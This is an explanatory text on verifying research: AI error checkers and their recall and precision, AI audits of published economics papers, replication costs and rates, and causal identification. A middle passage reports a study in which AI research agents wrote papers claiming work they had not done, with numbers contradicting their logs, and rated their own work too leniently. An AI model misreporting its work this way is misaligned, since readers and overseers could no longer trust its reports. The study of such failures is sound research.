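When a study turns out to be unreliable, people should return to what they believed before reading it, but they sometimes conclude that the opposite of its claim is true. Suppose someone thought there was a 50 percent chance that AI tools help scientists discover materials, and the MIT student's paper raised this to 80 percent. If they now give the paper no weight, they should go back to 50 percent. Dropping to 20 percent would require evidence that the tools don't work.

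A corrected calculation can itself be evidence, if the data are sound. The corrected debt averages are a good reason to doubt that growth collapses when debt reaches 90 percent of GDP. But high-debt countries still grew more slowly on average, so the averages don't show that debt is harmless. They also don't show that cutting debt would raise growth, because slow growth may have caused some of the debt.

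## Automated search for errors in empirical papers

Most of the critics in those famous cases already suspected a particular paper, but software can search thousands that nobody suspects. GRIM and statcheck each look for one kind of contradiction between printed numbers. Checkers built on large language models read the whole paper, often with its code and data, and look for many kinds of error.

An error that a checker reports is usually easy to confirm or dismiss. If the report names a line of code, for example, a reader can check that line. A report of "no errors found" gives the reader no specific error to check, so how reliable it is depends on the checker's recall, the share of real errors it finds. The checker's precision, the share of its reported errors that are real, determines how much time readers lose to false alarms.

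### The CRED benchmark

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott wanted to find out whether they could trust automated checkers with their 1,000 AI-written papers. So they wrote a codebook, CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects), that classifies the errors a policy evaluation can contain, and built a benchmark on it. A checker's score is the share of known errors it detects. By September 2026, they had tested 80 combinations of model and settings on papers with one error and 18 on papers with two, and had run 10 repeatedly to see whether the results were stable.

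By February 2026 the best models found about 83 percent of the single errors, up from about 30 percent for the first reasoning models eighteen months earlier. In July, OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99 percent. The lowest price of a checker that finds 50 percent of errors fell about 90-fold in a year, and the lowest price of one that finds 20 percent fell more than 400-fold in eight months.

The 99 percent figure has limits, because recall falls when a paper contains more than one error, as many real papers do. The checkers' confidence scores are also poorly calibrated. If they were well calibrated, nine out of ten findings rated 90 percent likely would be real. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found the scores too unreliable to use for deciding which papers a person can skip.

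Precision was measured for Codex 5.5, the leader in recall at the time, but not for the model that reached 99 percent recall. An expert judged whether the errors Codex reported were real. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) points out that a checker can reach any recall by flagging more, so a recall figure means little without the rate of false alarms. False alarms are hard to count, though. In that study, the checker flagged problems in test items that the researchers had believed were clean, and some of those problems were real, such as a reported run that no file performed.

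CRED also covers only the errors in its codebook, which Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott don't claim is complete. They distinguish between what a checker can verify in principle and what it can't. A benchmark needs test cases with known answers. Nobody knows what participants in the job-training programme would have earned without it, so recall can't measure how well a checker judges those earnings.

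### What "no errors found" is worth

An AI checker has scanned all 1,000 AI-written papers. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes a report in *The Economist* that every paper had errors and 842 had at least one severe error. Some of these errors invalidated the headline result.

Suppose that 84 percent of a batch of 1,000 papers have a severe error, and that a checker never raises a false alarm. With 99 percent recall, it misses about 8 of the 840 faulty papers and passes the 160 sound ones, so a paper that passes has a 5 percent chance of containing a severe error. With 83 percent recall, it misses about 143 faulty papers, and the chance rises to 47 percent.

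False alarms also make a pass less reassuring, because they reduce the share of passing papers that are sound. If the checker wrongly flags half of the sound papers, only 80 sound papers pass, along with the 8 or 143 faulty ones.

| Papers with a severe error | Recall | Sound papers wrongly flagged | Papers that pass but have an error | Flagged papers that have an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 percent | 99 percent | none | 5 percent | 100 percent |
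| 84 percent | 83 percent | none | 47 percent | 100 percent |
| 84 percent | 99 percent | half | 10 percent | 91 percent |
| 84 percent | 83 percent | half | 64 percent | 90 percent |
| 10 percent | 99 percent | half | 0.2 percent | 18 percent |
| 10 percent | 83 percent | half | 4 percent | 16 percent |

When only 10 percent of papers have a severe error, nearly all the papers that an automated checker passes are sound, but so are more than four-fifths of the papers it flags. Someone therefore has to check every flag before accusing anyone of a mistake.

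The 84 percent figure itself comes from a checker. If that checker caught 99 percent of the papers with severe errors and wrongly flagged half of the sound ones, its 842 flags would imply that only about 700 papers had a severe error.

Errors outside the codebook matter more than the last few points of recall on errors within it. Suppose each faulty paper has one severe error, a tenth of these errors are of kinds the checker never finds, and it finds 99 percent of the rest with no false alarms. Overall recall is then 89 percent, and the chance that a passing paper has a severe error is 36 percent, compared with 5 percent if the checker found 99 percent of all severe errors.

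A paper with several errors is less likely to pass, but the checker is also less likely to find all of them. If a paper has three severe errors and the checker has an independent 83 percent chance of finding each, it will miss all three 0.5 percent of the time and find all three 57 percent of the time. An author who corrects every error the checker reports may therefore still have a faulty paper.

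Running the checker again helps only if it might find errors it missed before. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes AI tools for economic theory, warns that if the model that writes an argument and the model that checks it share a mistake, the mistake will go undetected. This is a particular worry when similar models write and check the same papers.

### A scan of papers accepted by leading journals

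*The Economist* worked with Refine, a company that sells automated checks of research. Refine randomly selected 100 papers that five leading economics journals had accepted in the first nine months of 2026. Several AI models reviewed the papers, and a person then looked over the results for serious errors. The review flagged 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, and about one paper in ten had at least one grave error. Given sampling error alone, the share among all the papers those journals accepted in that period could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 18 percent.

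### The audit of Saez and Zucman

Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, of the University of California, Berkeley, are known for their research on inequality and the taxation of wealth. In October 2026 an anonymous author posted *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*, an AI audit of 138 papers by one or both of them, many with co-authors. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra examined each paper separately. They recomputed the main numbers from the authors' files and, where possible, from original sources such as tax statistics. A third AI agent tried to refute every reported problem, dropped those it refuted, and looked for others.

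The audit lists 2,035 problems, 147 of them serious enough to change a headline number. It reports that 69 percent of the papers have at least one problem, apparently counting only the 147 serious ones.

A reader can check some of these findings quickly. One concerns a July 2026 working paper on a British minimum tax, which would charge households worth more than £100 million the difference between 2 percent of their wealth and the income tax they already pay. The paper assumes they pay income tax equal to 0.2 percent of their wealth. According to the audit, a study the paper cites assumes 1.2 percent for those worth up to £1 billion, which a reader can confirm or refute by opening that study. For a household worth £200 million, using the higher rate would lower the new tax from £3.6 million to £1.6 million. EconoTimes' *AI Audit Project Flags 2,035 Issues in Research* (2026) reports that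 the audit puts total revenue at about £8.01 billion, while the working paper estimates £10.41 billion.

Other findings are disagreements about assumptions. The audit criticises a paper for assuming that shareholders pay all corporate tax, whereas government agencies assume that workers and other investors pay part of it. Checking files cannot settle who really pays. Under the agencies' rules, the top 1 percent's tax rate has fallen by 8 to 10 points since 1950, compared with 13 in the paper.

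Of the major and moderate problems with a clear direction, 97 percent overstate the paper's claim. Saez and Zucman's choices may usually have favoured their conclusions. The grading may also have produced some of the imbalance, because the third agent graded problems by how far they undermine a paper's headline claim, and an error that understates the claim doesn't undermine it. Running the same audit on papers by economists who reach opposite conclusions would help show how much of the imbalance comes from the grading.

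The economist Cowen (2026) made the audit widely known in a blog post, which credited it to an anonymous reader and called for "a radical revaluation" of the research. *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* (Kelkar, 2026) describes the reactions. Zucman called the episode a hit job, and answered that other researchers had scrutinised the research for years and that its code and data were public. The audit's author had shared neither. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. welcomed research becoming easier to check, but thought that an audit nobody can replicate can be ignored.

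Pielke's argument is convincing about the totals. Nobody can confirm "147 serious errors" or "97 percent" without working through the findings, and EconoTimes notes that the website cites no independent review of them. His argument is less convincing about a single finding with enough detail to check, because a reader can look up whether the cited study uses 1.2 percent, whoever raised the issue.

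### Why the three error rates are not comparable

| Papers scanned | Who judged the findings | Share with a serious error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 AI-written papers that nobody had reviewed | an AI checker | 84 percent |
| 100 papers accepted by leading journals | several AI models, then a person | about 10 percent |
| 138 papers by Saez, Zucman and co-authors | two AI agents, then a third | 69 percent |

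These figures don't show that Saez and Zucman's papers are seven times as likely to be seriously wrong as other published papers, because "severe", "grave" and "serious enough to change a headline number" are different standards. Refine flagged nearly three times as many issues per paper as the audit did (42 against 15), but counted far fewer papers as seriously wrong. This suggests the grading, and perhaps the human reviewer, strongly affected the results. The checkers also had different instructions, and probably different recall and false-alarm rates.

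The two sets of papers were also filtered differently. Journals had rejected the weakest submissions before Refine drew its sample, while the AI-written papers had passed no such filter. *The Economist* said its two scans were not directly comparable. A fair comparison would mix the papers, hide who wrote them, and use one checker and one severity scale.

### Locating a flaw and confirming it

Some errors are much harder to locate than a wrong tax rate. *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (Toda 2026) tested AI tools on four published theory papers, each with an error that Toda had helped to identify or correct. The clearest test was Jean Tirole's 1985 paper on asset bubbles, which has more than 2,000 citations. One of its proofs assumes that once dividends become negligible in the economy, the interest rate must settle where it would have been without them. But capital could instead shrink towards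 zero while the interest rate rises without limit.

Toda tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in May 2026, the same month a journal published the correction, with the model's memory and web search turned off. At first, ChatGPT Pro, Gemini, Claude and Refine all reported that the result was correct or had no serious problem. When Toda pointed to the doubtful step, ChatGPT Pro answered that it didn't follow. After several more prompts, it produced a counterexample with a complete proof, different from the published one. AI made the suspected flaw easier to check, but only after a person had identified it.

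ChatGPT Pro did better on two of the other papers, where it found the error after the first prompt. One proof assumed that a sequence of numbers that never settles down must keep jumping by at least some fixed amount. The model's counterexample was sin(log(*t* + 1)), which swings between −1 and 1 forever in ever smaller steps. A reader who remembers some calculus can confirm this in a minute or two. But journals had published corrections to both papers by 2023, so the corrections may have been in the model's training data.

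Toda's results are consistent with the 99 percent on CRED. The errors in CRED come from policy evaluations and are often mismatches between a paper and its code or data, whereas finding the flaw in Tirole's proof took an idea about how an economy might behave. Toda also tested only four papers, with models that came out before Codex 5.6 Sol.

Human reviewers may not set a high standard. Toda had co-written one of the four papers. Ten referees and advisers evaluated it before a journal published it, and as far as Toda could tell, none had read the proofs. Toda concludes that a competent person with a leading model would probably outperform a typical referee.

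### Judging whether research is worth doing

A paper can be free of errors and still not be worth reading. *The Economist* cites a comparison of the AI-written policy papers with published ones, which found that they differed mostly in their ideas, not their execution. An error search would miss most of that difference.

Off-the-shelf AI models do about as well as guessing when they judge research ideas. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that they matched scientists' choices between pairs of ideas 41 to 55 percent of the time (guessing would give 50 percent). The scientists agreed with each other only 61 percent of the time, which limits what such a test can show. Models trained on the scientists' ratings reached 62 to 69 percent in biology, so a model can learn which ideas scientists tend to prefer, but this doesn't show that those ideas turn out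 to be better. That is harder to check than a coding error, because nobody can point to a line in a proposal that settles it.

### Defects that a finished paper does not show

Some errors can't be found by reading the paper alone. An author might report the average of five runs when the computer's log shows only one. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looked for such errors in AI-written papers on physics, chemistry, materials science and related fields. Scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own work and set conditions that a good paper would have to meet. Nine AI agents then wrote a paper on each, and an AI judge compared the papers with the agents' code and logs.

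Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check. The most common reasons were claims of work the agent had not done, papers that did not match the code, and numbers that contradicted the logs. The agents knew these requirements in advance. None of the papers met all the scientists' conditions. Asking the agents to check their own work did not help much. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports that 58 of 64 self-assessments were too lenient.

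With the records available, checking the papers was much faster than producing them. The agents took about 1,943 hours to write the papers, and the judge took 63 hours to evaluate them, or 28 minutes per paper. These figures don't include the time the scientists spent preparing the conditions.

But the number of failures depends on the judge. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had a model from another company regrade 30 of the papers, and it passed twice as many as the original judge. They also checked 256 numerical claims by hand and found that about four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A program that only checked whether a number appeared somewhere in the files would have accepted 87 to 95 percent of these.

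Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a program that also tests whether the surrounding text identifies the right source. People confirmed 78 of the 85 claims it certified. But it certified only about a quarter of all the claims, and most of the others were also traceable to the right source. A pass is therefore good evidence that the number came from the stated run, but a failure is only weak evidence of an error and mostly means that a person has to look.

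Matching numbers to records can't expose an error that is repeated in all the records. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, a program that traced numbers to their sources caught every mismatch between a report, its results file and its log, but missed fabricated results that agreed across all three. A language model flagged 23 of 25 such fabrications and soundly explained what was wrong with 21 of them.

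## Repeating a study with new data, and what it costs

If someone invents a dataset and makes every record agree with it, a search through the records may find nothing wrong. Repeating the study with new data avoids this problem, because the new data don't depend on anything the first researchers wrote down. It can also expose a result that was just luck, which rerunning the original analysis on the same data will reproduce. But it usually takes much more time and money than rerunning the analysis.

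### What a replicator saves

The researchers who first study a question have to think of it, give up on ideas that don't work, design the study, and collect and analyse the data. Someone who repeats the study can skip some of this. The table gives invented costs for the job-training study and for a replication with the same number of participants.

| Part of the work | Original study | Replication |
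|---|---|---|
| Finding a question | $30,000 | $5,000 |
| Attempts that failed | $100,000 | nothing |
| Design and pilot survey | $50,000 | $15,000 |
| Collecting the data | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Analysis and writing | $70,000 | $30,000 |
| Total | $500,000 | $300,000 |

Here the replication costs 60 percent as much as the original. The saving is larger in fields where most ideas fail and smaller in fields where data are expensive.

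AI could shrink the relative saving. If it cut the cost of everything except data collection by 90 percent, the original study would cost $275,000 and the replication $255,000, so checking the claim would cost 93 percent as much as producing it.

### The cancer biology project

The best evidence on how much time and effort replication takes comes from the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which ran from 2013 to 2020. Its organisers wanted to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers, mostly on cancer in cells and mice. They completed 50 experiments from 23 papers, and the whole process took an average of 197 weeks per paper, or nearly four years (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021, *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*).

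An appendix to *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* shows how the cost per paper grew. The first budget was $25,000. The estimate had risen to $35,750 when peer review of the plans began, and to $42,017 when the experiments started. The final average, excluding administration and donated materials, was $52,574, more than twice the first budget. Grens, in *Reproducibility Initiative Shrinks*, reports that the organisers cut the number of papers from 50 to 37 as costs rose. Kwon reports a later cut in *Effort to Reproduce Cancer Studies Scales Down to 18 Papers*.

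The total spending of $1,524,640 implies that the average covers 29 papers, including six with no finished experiments. Dividing the total by the other 23 gives about $66,000 per paper.

The team could not repeat any of the 193 experiments from the published description alone, although repeating a study is supposed to take less design work than starting a new one. Papers left out details such as the catalogue numbers of chemicals, how many cells to inject into each mouse, and on which days to take measurements. The team had to ask the original authors, who were very or extremely helpful for 41 percent of experiments, but for 32 percent were no help at all or didn't reply. In one case the authors agreed to share a piece of DNA, but more than a year later the institutions still hadn't settled the legal agreement, so the team made the DNA from scratch.

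Complete instructions didn't always work either. Of the 76 experiments the laboratories started, 51 needed changes to plans that experts had already reviewed. In one of them, the mice didn't grow the tumours the rest of the experiment required.

### What a failed replication means

The psychologist Jason Mitchell argued in 2014 that we learn almost nothing from failed replications. He compared an experiment to a recipe. A cook who doesn't know what "medium heat" means may ruin the dish even if the recipe is right, and experiments also depend on skills that nobody writes down.

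Buck (2024) disagrees in *We Should Do More Direct Replications in Science*. Buck, who funded the cancer project while working at a foundation, says the papers mostly lacked basic information, not subtle skill. He also points out that drug companies fail to repeat much academic work, although they employ skilled teams and would profit from success.

One of Buck's own examples partly supports Mitchell. Two laboratories on opposite coasts of the United States worked together on breast cancer cells, and for about a year their results didn't match. After visiting each other, they discovered that how fast they stirred the samples affected the outcome. An outside team that failed to repeat either laboratory's result might have wrongly concluded that it was false. But the finding was also narrower than the laboratories had thought, because it depended on stirring speed, and they learned this only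 by attempting an exact repetition.

### When a replication repays its cost

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimated the value of replications in *How Much Should We Spend on Scientific Replication?* (2025). A typical grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is worth about $2.4 million and leads to about eight papers, or $300,000 per paper. For a replication, IFP raised the cancer project's average to $75,000 to allow for the missing costs. Its formula is

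return = (chance of overturning the study × research effort saved × cost of a paper) / cost of the replication

with the effort measured in papers. A return of 1 means that the money does as much for science as it would if spent on new research.

If an average biomedical paper published three years ago will receive 50 citations in its first 15 years, about 39 are still to come. IFP's assumptions imply that a failed replication would prevent roughly 10 of them. Most citations make little difference to the work that cites them, so IFP in effect counts each as about 3.6 percent of the effort that goes into a paper. Preventing 10 therefore saves 0.36 of a paper, or about $109,000. A replication has an 11 percent chance of overturning the study, so the expected saving is $12,000. Dividing that by $75,000 gives 0.16.

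| Expected citations in 15 years | Chance of overturning the study | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11 percent | 0.16 |
| 200 | 20 percent | 1.36 |
| 600 | 33 percent | 7.77 |

Delay also lowers the return. Repeating the study in the middle row six years after publication, instead of three, reduces it from 1.36 to 0.71, because other researchers have already built on the study. IFP concludes that the NIH could usefully spend about 1.4 percent of its budget on replications. Buck proposes at least 0.1 percent, and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. suggested at least 20 percent at his confirmation hearing for US health secretary.

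The 11 percent figure is a weak basis for the calculation because IFP derived it from the Institute for Replication's 110 reports, which cover reruns and reanalyses of existing data in economics and political science. Biomedical findings may fail much more often when someone collects new data. But even a 50 percent chance of failure would raise the return for the average paper only to about 0.73, so IFP's advice not to replicate papers at random still holds.

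The formula also leaves out replications that fail even though the original finding is true. Suppose 110 of 1,000 papers are wrong, and each replication has 80 percent power. About 178 of the 890 correct findings will then fail to replicate, along with nearly all of the 110 wrong ones. More than 60 percent of the failed replications would be of true findings, and abandoning those lines of work would be a loss. If a third of the papers are wrong, the figure falls to about 29 percent, which is another reason to concentrate on doubtful findings.

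The two costs also cover different amounts of work. The $300,000 pays for a whole paper, while the cancer team repeated only selected experiments, about two for each of the 23 papers. Repeating every experiment in a paper would cost more than $75,000.

For policy, though, the formula can greatly understate the benefit, because it counts only wasted research. Suppose a government spends $50 million a year on a training programme, and a $1 million replication has a 10 percent chance of correctly showing that the programme doesn't work. If the government would end the programme in response, the replication would save an expected $5 million in the first year, even if no researcher ever cited the original study.

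### How often findings replicate

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports how SCORE, the research programme that also organised reanalyses of 100 studies, used new data to test 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. Teams used the original materials where they could, and other researchers reviewed their plans in advance. The candidate papers were a random sample, but the teams chose studies they could afford and knew how to do. They started replications for 198 of the 1,500 eligible papers and finished 164. Expensive studies are probably underrepresented, and nobody knows whether they replicate more or less often than cheap ones.

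The replications found a statistically significant effect in the original direction for 49.3 percent of the papers, no significant effect for about 40 percent, and a significant effect in the opposite direction for about 10 percent. The success rate was 42.5 percent for the 24 papers in economics and 63.1 percent for the 13 in education, but with so few papers, chance could easily explain the difference.

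These rates depend on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues tried 13 measures and got rates from 28.6 to 74.8 percent. To see how the measures can disagree, suppose the original training study found a 5 percent rise in earnings, with a standard error of 2 percentage points, and a larger replication finds a 2 percent rise, with a standard error of 0.8 percentage points.

- The replication's estimate is 2.5 standard errors above zero, so it succeeds by the test of statistical significance.
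- Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 3.6 percent. The original 5 percent lies outside, so by this measure, the strictest of the 13, the replication fails.
- Combining the two studies, with more weight on the more precise one, gives 2.4 percent with a standard error of 0.7. This is significant, so the replication succeeds by the most generous measure. But the original result helps to confirm itself here, which is a problem if journals publish mainly significant results.

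The second result matters most to a ministry that needs a rise of at least 4 percent to justify the programme's cost. The first matters more if the ministry only wants to know whether the programme helps at all.

López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, tested the measures on simulated studies that resembled SCORE's. Typical sample sizes were too small for any of the measures to distinguish reliably between successful and failed replications, so comparing one original study with one replication is often inconclusive. For example, a replication of the training study with a confidence interval from −2.4 to 5.4 percent would be compatible with both no effect and the original 5 percent.

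López-Nicolás also combined each original study with its replication, using methods that correct for bias in the published result. The combined estimates were much closer to the replications than to the originals. Depending on the method, 59 to 81 percent of the pairs showed a nonzero effect. Many of the findings that failed to replicate may therefore be real but much smaller than published.

### Why a replication may need to be larger than the original

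SCORE measured many effects as correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. The median was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications.

Estimates are likely to shrink somewhat when a study is repeated if journals favour significant results. Suppose the training programme really raises earnings by 2 percent, and a study has a standard error of 2 percentage points. Its estimate has to reach 3.9 percent to be significant, so any significant rise will be at least about twice the true effect.

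A replicator who plans for the published effect will then collect too little data. For 80 percent power, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. With a true effect of 2 percent, this requires a standard error of 0.71 points instead of 2. Since the standard error falls with the square root of the sample size, the replication needs about 7.8 times as many participants. If the cost per participant stays the same, the data in the earlier example cost nearly $2 million instead of $250,000, and the replication costs four times as much as the original study.

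The same reasoning applies to correlations, where the number of people needed for 80 percent power is roughly 7.85 divided by the square of the correlation. A more exact formula gives 123 people for a correlation of 0.25 and 783 for 0.10.

SCORE's replications had a median sample size of 545, compared with 206 in the originals, and a median power of 99.6 percent to detect the published effect. But if the true correlation is 0.10, a study of 545 people has only about 65 percent power, so about a third of such replications would fail to detect a real effect.

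### The dispute over repeating a deworming trial

Starting in 1998, the economists Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer ran a trial of deworming pills in 75 Kenyan schools. Twenty years later, researchers compared the incomes and spending of former pupils. The charity evaluator GiveWell, which had directed $163 million to deworming by 2020, relies almost entirely on this trial for its estimate of the economic benefits. The combined results for income and spending show a gain of about 11 percent (standard error 6.6 points), which is not quite statistically significant.

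One proposal was a new ten-year deworming trial with 10,000 children. Earlier studies had cost about a dollar per child per year, so the proposal's estimated total was under half a million dollars.

A critic replied that this trial would be far too small. GiveWell multiplies the original effect by 0.13 because it doubts that the result would replicate, and by about 0.12 because worms are now less common where the charities work. That leaves a gain of about 0.17 percent. Detecting it with 80 percent power would take a standard error 108 times smaller than the original, and so a sample 11,664 (108²) times as large, or about 875,000 schools. If the original trial and one follow-up cost $1 million, the new trial would cost more than $11 billion.

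Another participant thought this much too pessimistic. They argued that most of the cost of research is researchers' salaries, which don't grow in proportion to the sample. They guessed that the trial would cost one or a few million dollars, which can't be right for a sample of this size. The 20-year follow-up surveyed 4,135 people, and 11,664 times as many is about 48 million. At a dollar per person per year, ten years would cost about 480 million dollars.

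But the trial may not need to be so large. GiveWell's 0.13 is an average over possibilities. If there is a 13 percent chance that the original effect was real and an 87 percent chance that there was none, the trial only has to distinguish the full effect, reduced to allow for fewer worms, from zero. That takes about 200 times the original sample, or about 70 times in the areas with the most worms among those where one of the charities works. Seventy times the original sample is about 290,000 people, which at a dollar per person per year would cost 2.9 million dollars over ten years. Tracing adults who have moved away and measuring their incomes would add to this.

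Another argument in the proposal is that a trial can be useful without reaching statistical significance, as long as it improves GiveWell's estimate. This is true, but a new trial as precise as the original would still have a standard error of 6.6 points. If the real gain is now 1.3 percent, the new trial's estimate would be below zero about 42 percent of the time.

More money doesn't shorten the wait for long-term results. Someone who wants new data on how deworming affects people's earnings 20 years later has to wait about 20 years or settle for earlier outcomes.

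### Using data that someone else collects

Replicators can avoid most of the cost if suitable data already exist. SCORE's teams did this for 66 of the 164 papers, using data that the original researchers had not analysed. They found a significant effect in the original direction for 51 percent of these papers, compared with 48 percent of those for which they collected new data. But the teams couldn't choose the sample size, and some existing datasets were too small to give high power.

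For other claims, researchers only have to wait for new data. If a paper says that shares of a certain kind earn higher returns, stock exchanges will go on recording prices whether or not anyone wants to check the claim. Later data also have the advantage that the authors couldn't have adjusted their analysis to fit prices that didn't exist yet.

Waiting for new data costs almost nothing but can take a long time. Suppose a trading strategy is claimed to earn an extra 0.5 percent a month, and its monthly returns have a standard deviation of 3 percent. A test would need about 280 months of new returns, or more than 23 years, to have 80 percent power to detect the extra return. By then, investors who read the paper may have copied the strategy and pushed the extra return towards zero. The claim could then fail on the new data even though it was true when it was made.

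A job-training programme creates new data each year only while it keeps enrolling people. Those data are cheap to use if the tax office already records earnings.

### Forecasting which findings will replicate

A good forecast of whether a claim would replicate could save the cost of some replications. One way to get a forecast is a prediction market, where people trade a contract that pays a dollar if a study replicates, so a price of 70 cents suggests a 70 percent chance. Another is to train a computer model on past replications.

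In 2025 the Center for Open Science began a public competition for automated forecasts. Tyner reports the results of all three rounds in *Predicting Replicability Challenge*. The organisers used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the claim replicates, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50 percent gives a score of 0.25.

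| Round | Teams | Claims scored | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replication rate, highest-rated fifth of claims | Replication rate, lowest-rated fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 132 | none | about 4 points above the lowest-rated | |
| 2 | 15 | 130 | 15 | 78 percent | 33 percent |
| 3 | 15 | 41 | 8 | 61 percent | 29 percent |

The results include only each team's best model, chosen after the outcomes were known, so they somewhat overstate how well the forecasts would do in practice. The third round was also small, with about eight claims in each fifth.

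In that round, the models could still tell stronger claims from weaker ones, but the claims they rated most likely to replicate did so much less often than forecast. A ministry therefore shouldn't accept a study because a model gives it a 90 percent chance of replicating. The forecasts are more useful for deciding what to replicate. In the third round, 71 percent of the lowest-rated claims failed, compared with 39 percent of the highest-rated. In IFP's formula, the return is proportional to the chance of overturning a study, so choosing from the lowest-rated claims instead of the highest-rated might nearly double the return.

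IFP also suggests drawing on scientists' private doubts by letting them vote on which studies to replicate or offer bounties for replications. Graduate students who have tried to build on a result often know it is unreliable, but many assume the mistake was theirs and say nothing.

Forecasts can't fully replace replications, because someone has to run enough replications to train the models and settle the bets. A forecast also predicts only whether a second study would get a similar result, and two studies can get similar results because they share the same bias.

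### Events that happen only once

No replication is an exact repeat. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that asked people about President Obama. Someone repeating it today could ask about Obama, who is no longer in office, or about the current president, who may provoke different reactions. The replicator has to decide which features of the original matter to the claim, and can get this wrong.

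Some claims can't be tested by even an approximate repeat. Suppose an economist says that the American stimulus of 2009 saved two million jobs. Nobody can run 2009 again without the stimulus. The next recession will offer another case, but it may have a different cause, and the government may respond differently. The United States has had about a dozen recessions since the Second World War. At that rate, 30 more would take nearly two centuries, and the economy would change a great deal in the meantime.

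Researchers can replicate parts of the argument instead. If the argument is that the stimulus worked partly because households spent the money they received, researchers can give money to randomly chosen households and record what they buy. They can do this at any time, but people who are afraid of losing their jobs may save more of the money than people in a normal year.

Economists can also look for many small cases inside one large event. Some states received more stimulus money per person than others, so economists can compare what happened to employment in each. This gives them 50 cases instead of one, but it measures the effect on some states relative to others, not the effect on the whole country. If the government later raises taxes everywhere to pay for the stimulus, employment may fall in every state, and the comparison will miss that loss. The states that received more money may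 also have had weaker economies to begin with.

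## Why data cannot confirm the assumptions behind a causal estimate

A study can estimate the effect of stimulus money by comparing states that received more with states that received less. The comparison shows the effect only if the two groups would otherwise have done equally well. Every estimate of a policy's effect needs an assumption of this kind. Because the assumption is about events that did not happen, a checker can't confirm it from the data.

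### Potential outcomes and selection bias

Suppose Elena would earn $23,000 next year if she took the job-training course and $22,000 if she didn't. These are her two potential outcomes, and the effect of the course on her is the $1,000 difference. But she will either take the course or not, so nobody will see both figures. Holland (1986) called this the fundamental problem of causal inference in *Statistics and Causal Inference*. He credited the statistician Donald Rubin with first applying potential outcomes to the study of causation, in 1974.

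People sometimes feel that they have seen both outcomes when they have only compared before and after. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on concludes that the switch did it, because the room was dark a moment earlier. Holland points out that this conclusion assumes the room would otherwise have stayed dark. If the light had been going on and off by itself all evening, flicking the switch once would show very little. Earnings are like that light, since they change from year to year even when a person takes no course.

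Researchers therefore usually estimate averages instead of individual effects. Let *Y*(1) be a person's earnings with the course and *Y*(0) their earnings without it, and let *D* be 1 for people who enrol and 0 for everyone else. E[*Y*(1) ∣ *D* = 1] is then the trainees' average earnings with the course. The data show the difference

E[*Y*(1) ∣ *D* = 1] − E[*Y*(0) ∣ *D* = 0]

Subtracting and adding E[*Y*(0) ∣ *D* = 1], the average that the trainees would have earned without the course, splits this difference into two parts:

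E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) ∣ *D* = 1] + (E[*Y*(0) ∣ *D* = 1] − E[*Y*(0) ∣ *D* = 0])

The part before the plus sign is the average effect of the course on the trainees. The part in round brackets is the selection bias, which is how much more the trainees would have earned than other people if nobody had taken the course.

### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose the trainees earn 21,000 dollars on average and other people earn 20,000. Here are two worlds in which that could happen:

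| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees' average with the course (in the data) | $21,000 | $21,000 |
| Other people's average without it (in the data) | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Trainees' average without it (never seen) | $20,000 | $21,000 |
| Effect of the course on the trainees | $1,000 | $0 |
| Selection bias | $0 | $1,000 |

In world A the course works, while in world B it does nothing and the trainees earn more only because abler people enrolled. The data file records what people actually earned, so it can be identical in both worlds.

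A rerun or a reanalysis uses the same file, so its result would be the same in both worlds. If the standard error is 400 dollars, a study with 100 times as many people would reduce it to 40, but the estimate would still be close to 1,000 dollars in both worlds. A replication in another city would also produce an estimate of about 1,000 dollars in both if abler people enrol there too.

Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, distinguishes two limits on what data can show. Statistical problems arise because samples are small, while identification problems would remain even with an unlimited sample. More data of the same kind makes existing conclusions more precise but doesn't allow new kinds of conclusion. Manski thinks identification is the core problem of the social sciences and the reason their disputes last so long. Researchers who make different assumptions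 can draw different conclusions from the same data without making a logical error.

New information can help. If the file also contained test scores, a researcher could compare trainees with equally able people who didn't enrol. But a sceptic could then describe two new worlds in which the trainees differ from the others in ambition rather than ability.

### What the data show without assumptions

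Manski first asks what the data show without any assumptions. Suppose half the people in a study take the course, and a year later 60 percent of the trainees have a job, compared with 40 percent of the others.

1. If everyone had taken the course, 60 percent of the trainees would have a job, as they do now. Among the others, the share could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. The share for the whole group is therefore between 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3 and 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8.
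2. If nobody had taken it, 40 percent of the others would have a job, and the trainees' share could be anything. The share for the whole group is between 0.2 and 0.7.
3. The average effect is the difference between these two shares. It is at least 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 and at most 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

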